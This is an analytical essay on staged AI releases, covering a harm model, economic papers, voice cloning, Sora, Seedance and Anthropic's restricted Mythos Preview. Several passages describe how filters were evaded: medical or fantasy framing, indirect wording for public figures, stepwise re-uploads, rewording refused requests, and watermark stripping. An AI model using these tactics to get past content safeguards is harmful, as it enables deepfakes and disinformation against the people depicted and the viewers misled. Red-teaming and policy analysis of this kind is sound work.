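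If *f* is 1% and *d* is 80%, staging is worth about 0.50 when the stage causes 1% of the harm, which is better than either withholding the system or releasing it at once. Staging is worth about −0.76 when the stage causes 80% of the harm, and it breaks even with withholding when the stage causes about 33% (*s* ≈ 0.33).

| Share of harm during the stage (*s*) | *d* = 20% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 80% | *d* = 100% |
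|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.62 | −0.06 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 10% | −0.66 | −0.15 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 30% | −0.74 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 80% | −0.94 | −0.85 | −0.76 | −0.70 |

Better monitoring helps a great deal when the stage causes little harm, but hardly at all when it causes most of the harm. Even a developer certain to discover the danger would do better to withhold the system if the stage caused more than about 45% of the harm.

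Whether staging is the better choice also depends on the alternative. With *d* at 80%, staging is better than releasing to everyone at once unless the stage causes more than 95% of the harm. A developer that has already decided to release a system will therefore nearly always find staging safer, but this doesn't show that the developer should release the system.

The formula favors staging in some ways. It assumes that the developer stops as soon as it finds a danger and that stopping works. It also treats *s* and *d* as independent, which can be badly wrong. For example, a single disaster might do all the harm and be the only thing that could reveal the danger. If it happened during the stage, the developer would learn of the danger too late. If it didn't, the developer would learn nothing and widen the release, and the disaster would happen then. Staging would prevent nothing and be worth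 slightly less than releasing at once. It can help with disasters only if something short of a disaster, such as a user's failed attempts, provides a warning.

### From spam to biological weapons

The harm from spam is spread across millions of messages, each of which does little damage. A stage with 1% of users should therefore cause roughly 1% of the harm, or somewhat more if spammers sign up early. Bulk sending is also fairly easy to notice, so *d* is high. But staging gains little because the total harm is small. If *H* were 2 instead of 20, releasing at once would be worth 0.80 and staging about 0.88.

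Fraud can ruin a victim, but each fraudster can usually reach only a limited number of people, so *s* is still fairly low. The main problem is *d*, because fraudsters' requests tend to look innocent and their victims complain to banks or the police, who may not know that anyone used an AI system. If *d* fell to 50%, staging would be slightly worse than withholding even if the stage caused only 1% of the harm.

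Cyberattacks vary more. *s* is low if each attack takes a lot of work against a single target, and much higher if a flaw affects software on millions of computers or a malicious program spreads by itself. The speed of repair also matters, because attackers can keep using a flaw until people install the fix. Victims notice ransomware, which locks their files until they pay, far sooner than they notice espionage. An attacker may also need the model only for one difficult piece of code and do the rest on their own computer, where the developer can't see it. The formula leaves out a benefit of a stage limited to people who defend computer systems, who could reduce *H* itself by repairing flaws before the wider release.

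With biological weapons, one successful user could do most of the damage, particularly if the disease spread from person to person. *s* is then an average over whether such a person is among the early users. If the stage is a random 1% of users and only one person would ever succeed, *s* is about 1%, but there is also only about a 1% chance that the stage includes this person and so could reveal anything about him. A larger stage raises both figures. The developer's best hope is to catch him asking suspicious questions long before he has a weapon. But he may ask them in innocent-looking pieces, and he may need months or years to build the weapon, by which time the developer could have widened access to everyone. Testing by experts is a much better way to learn about this kind of misuse, because they can check whether a model gives dangerous help without offering that help to anyone who would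 use it.

### Three economic models

Economists have recently built more general models of how quickly to release a technology that might be harmful. They reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector chooses when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

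In this model, society learns about the danger just by waiting. Let *μ* be the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, and *λ* the rate at which it would arrive. As long as no disaster happens, *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*). In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, *μ* would be about 8%. A sector should switch to the new technology once its gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the risk of being stuck with the technology.

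Adoption is usually best when it starts slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speeds up later. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster, while a short delay matters less when the long-run gains are so large. If the potential damages are small, faster progress favours faster adoption. The exact number of years shouldn't be taken seriously, since Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI.

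The model gives a reason to release a technology slowly, but not to release it in order to learn about it, because people in the model would learn just as quickly if nobody used it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave deliberate experimentation in a few sectors to future work.

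Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harms only by using the technology. In his two-period model, releasing a harmful technology to a share *x* of its potential users reveals that it is harmful with probability *x*. When a planner can fully reverse the release, the best choice is to release to everyone or to nobody. For example, suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, with a 10% chance that it also does damage of 15 per period, and the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Releasing to everyone loses 0.5 on average in the first period, but the planner then knows whether the technology is harmful and can expect to gain 0.81 in the second, after this discount.

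The release can be reversed, but reversing it does not undo the damage from the first period. A planner may be unwilling to accept that damage if it consists of deaths.

Gans also considers users who can't give up the technology. The gain from learning is then proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), the chance of discovering the harm multiplied by the share of users the planner can still protect. This gain is zero if the planner releases to nobody, because nothing is learned, or to everyone, because nobody is left to protect. To learn about the harm, an optimistic planner who would otherwise have released to everyone may start with fewer users, and a moderately pessimistic one who would otherwise have refused may allow a limited release.

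Small stages reveal very little in this model. A 1% release has only a 1% chance of revealing a danger, compared with 80% in the worked example above. If the planner began with a 10% estimate of the risk and saw no harm, they would lower the estimate only to 9.9%.

The better assumption about learning depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works well for products like drugs but thinks it works less well when the harm depends on how people behave. By that standard, developers need real use more to learn about fraud than to learn about biological weapons.

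Some harms would not show up in a laboratory or a small trial. An article in Business & Finance gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented a lead additive for petrol, which caused lead poisoning, and the refrigerant Freon, which released chemicals that depleted the ozone layer. A trial with a few thousand refrigerators would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, because that damage came from the total quantity of Freon in use.

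*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) comes closest to modelling a staged release. In its model, a developer can beta test a system on a small group, observe the harm to society, and then release or withdraw it. Even a tiny test group is assumed to reveal the harm perfectly. Requiring a regulator's approval before release is not enough, because developers still build systems that are too risky. Making developers liable for the harm works if they can pay for all of it. If the law limits what they have to pay, combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome, provided testing is cheap.

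In a later version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), developers can be more optimistic than the rest of society. Liability then deters them too little, because they don't expect to cause much harm. The best policy is for a regulator to decide whether a system needs a limited test, and then approve it or have it withdrawn based on the results. Tests in this version can also fail to yield information. A test on *n* people succeeds with probability (*n*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of people that guarantees a result and *α* is less than 1. If *α* is 0.5, a test on 1% of *κ* has a 10% chance of success.

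Because *α* is less than 1, the first few testers are the most informative, and some testing is always worthwhile if the system is too risky to release at once. This is doubtful for rare misuse, because while a stage is small, doubling the number of users roughly doubles the chance of including a misuser. The first hundred people are therefore about as informative as the next hundred. In the model, harm is also proportional to the number of users, which rules out the case where one user does most of the damage.

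In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, testing has no role if nobody can reverse a release. The regulator should permit a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, and otherwise forbid it. Gans finds that a limited irreversible release can be worthwhile, but the two papers mean different things by irreversible. In Gans's model, the early users are stuck with the technology, but the planner can still keep it from everyone else. That could describe a hosted model that its first customers have come to depend on. Published weights are closer to the case in Guerreiro and colleagues, because the first people to download them can pass them on to anyone.

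### Whether progress is gradual enough

Guerreiro and colleagues assume in a 2023 model that the more a system differs from existing ones, the more uncertain its harms are. In their model, when a release is irreversible and testing is impossible, the best policy is to limit how novel each system can be. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on progress already being gradual enough that lessons from one system apply to the next.

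OpenAI expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and considers this steady growth an advantage for safety. It says that people who expected AI to advance in a sudden leap thought releasing ChatGPT was bad for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

Sam Altman has applied similar reasoning to severe risks. In a 2025 interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, he said he expected serious or potentially serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and long-term risks that were hard to imagine precisely. He still believed that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

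thezvi agrees that iterative deployment is useful at present, with proper precautions, but does not expect this to last. AI doesn't have to become superhuman overnight for a new model to pass a point where the old safeguards stop working or no longer match the threat. He calls such points phase changes and thinks that GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 are plausible examples. He also thinks it quite likely that safeguards will fail just when failure becomes far more dangerous, because the same new capabilities could cause both.

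Even if progress is gradual, as OpenAI believes, the company could be wrong about how much it can learn from each system. If an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack about 12% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to about 36%, and at 99% to about 82%. A developer that counted only completed attacks would see a small improvement in the model turn an occasional problem into a common one. It would have more warning if it also studied failed attempts.

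The other objection is thezvi's argument that people who wait to see the effects of an exponential trend before they respond will inevitably respond too late. If the harm people could do with AI doubled every six months, and a developer took a year to notice and fix a problem, the potential harm would have quadrupled by the time the fix arrived. Such a delay matters more for a single attack that cannot be undone than for spam, where a late fix still prevents most of the harm.

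He also disputes OpenAI's account of the reactions to ChatGPT. In his view, its release mainly set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, and brought OpenAI money and attention. None of this depended much on whether progress was gradual, and withdrawing ChatGPT could hardly have reversed it.

The two sides are closer on the most serious risks. OpenAI says the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might release technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself. That would prevent most misuse of the model, but OpenAI would learn almost nothing about how people with access would misuse it. thezvi thinks iterative deployment can be great if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. For permanent harms, developers would have to stop on weaker evidence than they would like, because stronger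 evidence might come only from the harm itself.

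## The gradual release of voice cloning and realistic video

The feared misuses of voice cloning and realistic video were obvious before anyone released the tools. A fraudster who can copy a voice from a short recording can phone a grandmother and pretend to be her grandson, and anyone who can make realistic video of a real person can make sexual deepfakes or false news footage.

Developers could anticipate what people would try with voice cloning and realistic video before releasing them. They could still use a limited release to learn which safeguards fail and how valuable the legitimate uses are, but they would learn little from a selected group about how often the general public would misuse the tools.

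### Three approaches to voice cloning

Some developers of voice cloning withheld their models. OpenAI previewed its model with a few partners, and the startup ElevenLabs released its tool to everyone and restricted it later.

| System | Recording needed | Who could clone a voice | Check that the speaker consented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox (Meta, June 2023) | 2 seconds | Only Meta's researchers | Not applicable |
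| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, June 2024) | 3 seconds | Only Microsoft's researchers | Not applicable |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | 15 seconds | A small group of partners | Partners had to obtain explicit consent |
| ElevenLabs (January 2023) | Over a minute | Any registered user, then only paying ones | A ticked box, as of March 2025 |
| Custom voices (OpenAI, October 2026) | Up to 60 seconds | Eligible business customers | A recording of the speaker giving consent |

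Meta kept Voicebox and its code private because of the risk of misuse. It published a paper and some samples, and described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's speech from real speech. Microsoft called VALL-E 2 purely a research project and said it had no plans to put it into a product. Neither company appears to have released its model since, though Meta offered public demonstrations of Audiobox, a successor to Voicebox, in late 2023.

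Keeping Voicebox private limited what Meta could learn about misuse. Meta could test its classifier on Voicebox's own output, for example, but not on recordings that a fraudster had altered to get past it. Withholding Voicebox probably didn't prevent much fraud either, because anyone could already clone a voice with ElevenLabs.

### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in its products, but did not release the ability to copy a particular person's voice. About a year later it began testing voice cloning privately with trusted partners. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) names five of them, including an education company, a maker of communication apps for people with disabilities, and a health system whose doctors were helping patients who had lost their speech.

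The partners had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated, and could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. Under these conditions, any fraud would have been surprising, and OpenAI reported none, describing only beneficial uses.

One of those uses, though honest, did show how little an impostor would need from a victim. Doctors restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from the audio of a video she had recorded for a school project. An impostor could presumably do the same with a stranger's old video.

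OpenAI also recommended that banks stop using customers' voices to verify their identity. It did not need the preview to learn that a cloned voice can pass these checks. *AI cloned voices take over YouTube Twitch and Spotify* recounts how a Vice reporter had used an ElevenLabs clone of his voice to get into his own bank account.

OpenAI decided not to release Voice Engine widely at the time. By late October 2026, it was offering voice cloning to eligible customers, who have to apply through its sales team. OpenAI's developer guide doesn't mention Voice Engine, so it is unclear whether the service uses the same model. The customer has to upload a sample of the voice and a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence of consent in one of 16 languages. The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script, and the two recordings have to match. Any API customer can create a new voice from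 a written description, but OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person.

The consent recording resembles a safeguard OpenAI had already called for in March 2024, when it said any broad deployment should verify that the original speaker was knowingly taking part. The preview may have helped OpenAI work out the details, but OpenAI has published nothing to show that the partners' experience changed its plans. The patient in the preview who lost her fluent speech might be unable to read the consent sentence, so unless OpenAI makes exceptions, its current rule could exclude one of the people who benefited most.

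### ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs announced its beta on 23 January 2023, according to Harrison Dupré's *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*. ForkLog reported that any registered user could clone a voice from a sample longer than a minute. Within a week, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were sharing clips of cloned celebrity voices reading hate speech. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) describes guides on the forum to finding suitable recordings and getting around the tool's usage limits. The Verge's reporters cloned Joe Biden's voice and had it announce an invasion of Russia.

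ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse on 30 January and asked the public for suggestions. Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused to make deepfake* reports that the company was considering asking users for payment details or identification, having them read out a set text to show that the voice was theirs, or manually checking each request. Two days later the company said it would stop free users from cloning voices. According to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*, it blamed "free anonymous accounts" for the malicious clips and promised a tool for recognising its audio.

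This was a quick response, and payment was probably the cheapest for the company of the remedies it was considering. But payment doesn't show that the person whose voice is being copied agreed to it. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies had not taken basic steps against unauthorised cloning. These four, including ElevenLabs, only asked users to tick a box saying they had permission, NBC Miami reported. A fifth company, Resemble AI, required a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing an existing recording from a computer. Only Descript, which required a spoken consent statement, had a somewhat effective safeguard. Even that could fail if someone cloned the voice with another service and had the clone read the statement. OpenAI's consent recording has the same potential weakness,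 though its vetting of customers should make such an attack harder.

Later misuse partly matched that of the first week. The clips that circulated in January 2023 included fakes of Biden, and a year later voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of his voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The magician who made the recording told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs and that it had cost him a dollar, so the payment rule had been little obstacle.

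Fraud was much harder to see in that first week than the shocking clips on 4chan, because people post those to get an audience, while a scammer who imitates somebody's son wants only the parents to hear it. ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip to the account that made it, but somebody has to suspect the clip and report it first, and victims of phone scams rarely have a recording. The company reported "an increasing number" of misuse cases without giving a figure, so its open launch provides no estimate of how common any kind of misuse was.

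### Sora's first testers

OpenAI announced its video generator, Sora, in February 2024. Over the next nine months, more than 300 artists, designers and filmmakers in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests to the model, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). Red teamers in nine countries also examined more than 15,000 videos between September and December.

OpenAI mostly learned from the artists where it could be less strict. They said that visible watermarks interfered with their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without them. It kept hidden metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording a file's origin. OpenAI also concluded that artists needed more freedom with sensitive subjects than ChatGPT allows. The artists' requests gave OpenAI realistic material for testing its filters, and it says early use helped it decide where to add restrictions.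 It gives no example of an artist misusing Sora or finding a new way to misuse it. Even if none of the 300 had misused Sora, the rule of three would only have given an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of misuse.

The red teamers made about 3% as many videos as the artists had made requests, but they found nearly all of the specific weaknesses that OpenAI describes. Medical, science fiction and fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content, and suggestive wording and metaphors could get past the filters. The red teamers also built up forbidden videos in steps, by re-uploading the most worrying video that Sora had generated and using the editing tools to push it further. These findings led OpenAI to strengthen its filters and so changed the wider release, but they came from testing rather than ordinary use.

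### The artists' protest

On 26 November 2024, some of the artists with early access to Sora put a simple interface on the website Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with it. They complained in an open letter that OpenAI was using hundreds of artists as unpaid testers and as publicity, and that it had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI suspended access for all the artists after about three hours. It said participation was voluntary and nobody had been obliged to give feedback.

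The protesters objected to how OpenAI treated them, and they don't seem to have wanted to help anyone commit fraud. But they showed that trusted testers can have their own reasons to break the rules of a release stage, and that access given to one group can quickly spread to everyone. Because Sora still ran on OpenAI's servers, the company could at least cut off the artists and the public at the same time.

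The approval rule limited what OpenAI could learn. The company notes in its system card that a protest scene might be harmless in a film but disinformation if someone presents it as news. Much of the danger therefore depends on how a video circulates, and OpenAI had decided in advance which of the artists' videos could circulate.

### From the public release to Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December 2024, less than two weeks after the protest. The main precaution was a limit on depicting real people. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reports that only a small set of invited testers could make videos of humans. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes a narrower limit on uploading images and videos of people. The company planned to extend the upload feature as its protections against deepfakes improved,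 and promised to monitor the pilot closely and use what it learned.

This pilot was better designed than the artists' stage because it isolated the most dangerous feature and OpenAI had a specific question to answer. But OpenAI published no figures on how the testers used the feature, and its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) mentions lessons from the first Sora only in general terms.

| Date | Who could use Sora | Main rules on real people |
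|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2024 | Adult ChatGPT subscribers, outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | Only a pilot group could upload images or videos of people |
| 30 September 2025 | Invited users of a free app with Sora 2 | Living people only with their consent, through a "cameo" |
| 16 October 2025 | The same | No videos of Martin Luther King Jr.; other estates could ask for exclusion |
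| By 23 March 2026 | Users of the app and website | Photos of people allowed if the user declared that they had consented |

Sora 2 made more realistic videos and added sound. Users could record their own likeness as a cameo and decide who else could use it. OpenAI blocked all uploaded videos, uploaded photographs of realistic people, and requests that named public figures. These rules were much stricter than asking users to tick a box, which suggests that OpenAI wasn't yet confident enough to extend the pilot's approach to everyone.

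*Dream machine* (2026) argues that the new app mattered more than the model, because it moved AI video from a prompt window on a desktop computer to a social feed on teenagers' phones. Like Grok's editing button, the feed could encourage misuse that a private tool would not. The release to artists could not have shown this, because they had no such feed.

OpenAI described the launch as limited because people needed an invitation. But Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs as it shifts focus* cites an estimate of 100,000 downloads on the first day, and the app passed a million within five days. Some people who downloaded it may not have had an invitation. Even so, this stage was far larger than the DALL·E 2 preview and included many people OpenAI had not chosen.

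### Complaints about the dead

*Forgiveness Before Permission* explains that OpenAI's rules protected living people but allowed videos of dead celebrities. Users filled the feed with these videos, whose subjects included the actor Robin Williams and the physicist Stephen Hawking, as well as King. Williams's daughter Zelda compared such AI videos to over-processed hot dogs made out of people's lives, in an Instagram post that MPR News (2025) quotes.

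King's daughter Bernice also objected. On 16 October, 16 days after the launch, OpenAI and the King estate announced that the company had paused depictions of King, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). OpenAI said that there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately control how people use their relatives' likenesses. A dead person's representatives could also ask OpenAI to exclude that person's likeness. It wasn't clear whether each family would have to make its own request, as Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (2025).

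Some of these videos may not have been misuse, since OpenAI's rules permitted them and many users were probably joking. The episode is a fairly good example of a developer learning from a release stage and changing its rules within weeks. However, OpenAI could have found the gap by reading its own policy and asking a few families what they thought. The launch added evidence of how many people would use the exception and how strongly relatives would object. Gathering that evidence through a launch burdened the families, and those who wanted a relative excluded still had to find out about the videos and complain.

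The rule for living people didn't always work either. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos without his consent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* reports that OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its filters after talks with him and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Two large talent agencies had already withdrawn their clients from Sora 2.

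### What outside tests found

Before the launch, OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards with thousands of adversarial prompts. The share of unsafe videos they blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. These rates are for single attempts, and users can try again. If each attempt to make a violent video had an independent 4.9% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

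In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested whether Sora 2 would make videos of false news stories, something OpenAI had not reported on. Working for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, they took the 20 most recent false claims in its database that did not centre on named officials. They asked for a video of each, and reworded the request up to twice if Sora refused. Sora made 11 of the videos at the first attempt and five more after rewording, for a total of 16, or 80%.

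With only twenty claims, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, even if the claims were a random selection. But the result is still hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier report that the first Sora's filter caught 98% of deceptive election content in a test on about 500 artificial prompts. Sora 2 made videos for all three of NewsGuard's false claims about fraud in Moldova's election. The models and tests were different, but a developer who relied on the earlier figure would have been badly overconfident.

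The NewsGuard analysts also got around the ban on public figures once. On 10 October, Sora refused to depict Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by name but produced a man resembling him when the analysts asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same request failed five days later, so OpenAI may have closed the loophole. Similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk did not work. OpenAI's red teamers had already reported in 2024 that indirect wording could defeat the first Sora's filters.

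All of these were deliberate tests, so they don't show how many users were trying to deceive anyone. But Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos in circulation that people cited as evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. The videos got millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok. Many viewers seemed to believe them even though they still carried the Sora watermark.

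That is a bad sign for watermarks, which had been one of OpenAI's main safeguards against deception. They are also easy to remove, and a free online tool erased one in about four minutes. 404 Media's *Sora 2 watermark removers flood the web* quotes a security expert, Rachel Tobac, who had also seen tools that strip out the hidden metadata. The artists had told OpenAI how watermarks affected people who make videos, but had no way of telling it how they would affect the strangers who watch them.

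### The end of Sora

By 23 March 2026, OpenAI had relaxed its rule on photographs. According to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could make videos from pictures of family and friends after declaring that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos. The declaration still resembles the tick-box that Consumer Reports had criticised in voice cloning, because the person in the photograph does not confirm it.

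The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on other products, and CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* notes that the app was losing popularity. Neither gives misuse as a reason. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April and the API was due to end on 24 September. The closure is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have withdrawn Sora because of what it had learned. The closure also cut short the experiment with photographs, and OpenAI has published no results from that experiment.

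### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 in a limited beta in February 2026, according to The Keyword's *OpenAI shuts down Sora killing Disney deal*. The model can combine text, images, audio and video in one request. Within days, the technology blogger Pan Tianhong reported that it had produced a voice much like his own from a photograph of his face, without any recording of his voice. Pan has published many videos, so the model presumably learned to associate his face with his voice during training.

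Press reports at the time said that ByteDance suspended the feature and began requiring people to record their own face and voice before they could create a digital double. Among these tools, this is the best example of a limited release revealing something unexpected. A developer would normally check for consent when somebody uploads a voice recording, but here there was no recording to check. An honest user discovered the problem by trying the model on himself, and ByteDance changed the product before a wider release.

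Other misuse was easier to predict. In the same month, a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread online, and Hollywood studios complained that Seedance was copying actors and films without permission. When ByteDance added the model to its video editor, CapCut, in March, it reportedly blocked users from making videos out of images or footage that contained real faces. The block should prevent many deepfakes of private individuals, because the model is unlikely to reproduce their faces from a name alone. It protects celebrities less, because users can still describe them in a text prompt. The film-maker who posted the fight said he had made it with a two-line prompt.

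## Restricted access to models with advanced cyber capabilities

ByteDance applied its block on real faces to all CapCut users. By contrast, developers of models that could find and exploit software flaws began in 2026 to set different rules for different users. A bank's security team, for example, could get help that the developer would refuse to give a stranger.

Developers had a practical reason to consider the user as well as the request. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw in her company's software first has to find it, and often has to show that an attack on it would work. A criminal needs to do the same, so a filter that checks only the request can't easily distinguish the two. If it blocks both, it takes a useful tool away from people who make software safer.

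### A head start or a source of evidence

Restricted access can give defenders time to repair their software before attackers get a comparable model. It can also give the developer evidence of how people misuse the capability. Developers tend to mention both aims in the same announcement, but the two require giving access to different users.

A developer that wants to give defenders a head start should pick organisations whose software many people rely on, ideally all honest, and can measure success by counting the flaws they repair. But to learn about misuse, it needs some dishonest users, or at least some it knows nothing about.

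Defenders also get a model with fewer safeguards, since the safeguards would block their work. The developer therefore can't learn from their use how well those safeguards would hold up against an attacker. A restricted release could give defenders the head start it was meant to provide while the developer learns almost nothing about misuse.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations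 that build or maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to pay for their work.

Anthropic called this arrangement Project Glasswing and described it mainly as a head start. The company promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and on any repaired flaws it could disclose.

In its first report, after 45 days, Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were that serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 (14%).

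Finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the data suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. The share of flaws patched is also low partly because maintainers customarily get 90 days to patch a flaw. But Schneier is right that outsiders could check very little of what Anthropic reported.

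The report has no findings about misuse of the model. The one crime it describes is an attempted $1.5 million fraudulent bank transfer, which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop. The 10,000 flaws found through Glasswing, a project meant to repair software, are therefore not evidence that limited deployment reveals misuse.

### Unauthorised users

The people known to have broken the rules of this stage came from outside the group Anthropic had selected. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg's source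 said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company saw no indication of wider activity.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the group had been using the model for two weeks when the story appeared, and still had access. Anthropic may have noticed earlier without saying so, but it said only that it was investigating a report. This is a discouraging sign for its detection rate at that stage, because outsiders should be easier to spot among about 50 known organisations than fraudsters are among the general public. The group's use was apparently harmless, but that claim depends on the word of someone familiar with the group.

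The April group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so vetting the users would not have stopped it. When Anthropic added partners in June, it said each would have to meet its security requirements before getting access. That helps against a careless partner but not against access through a supplier.

### The White House's objection

On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos Preview. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) puts the number of companies at 120. This seems to be the planned total, since The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes adding about 70 companies to the existing 50.

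Bloomberg confirmed the objection through an anonymous administration official, and Anthropic declined to comment. Two news organisations have reported the objection separately, but the government's reasons are known only second-hand. Officials were worried about security and computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the government, and others thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. The National Security Agency was already a user. One guess is that the worry about security came partly from the unauthorised access, which had been reported eight days earlier.

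On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. This brought the total to around 200, well above the number the White House had reportedly opposed. The new partners included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Techzine cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

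### Trying the safeguards on a weaker model

Anthropic planned to test its safeguards separately, on a model that would do less harm if they failed. It released this model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the public about a week after announcing Glasswing. During training, Anthropic had experimented with ways to limit the model's cyber skills, and it added safeguards that automatically detect and block high-risk cyber requests. Security professionals whose work these safeguards blocked could apply for an exemption through a new Cyber Verification Program.

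Releasing Opus 4.7 was a better way to learn about misuse than Glasswing. Anyone could use the model, so its users must have included some who wanted to attack other people's systems, and they faced safeguards of the kind Anthropic hoped to rely on later. The release was also a good way to find out how often the safeguards obstructed honest programmers.

Opus 4.7 was also a less attractive target, because someone able to defeat its safeguards would gain little from the weaker model and might save a working method for a stronger one. OpenAI had a similar problem with the smaller versions of GPT-2.

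Anthropic said that real-world use of Opus 4.7 would help it work towards a broad release of models like Mythos. When it explained that release two months later, it presented test results but no findings from Opus 4.7's use.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. The two statements were one week apart, although Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked that less than three months had passed since Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

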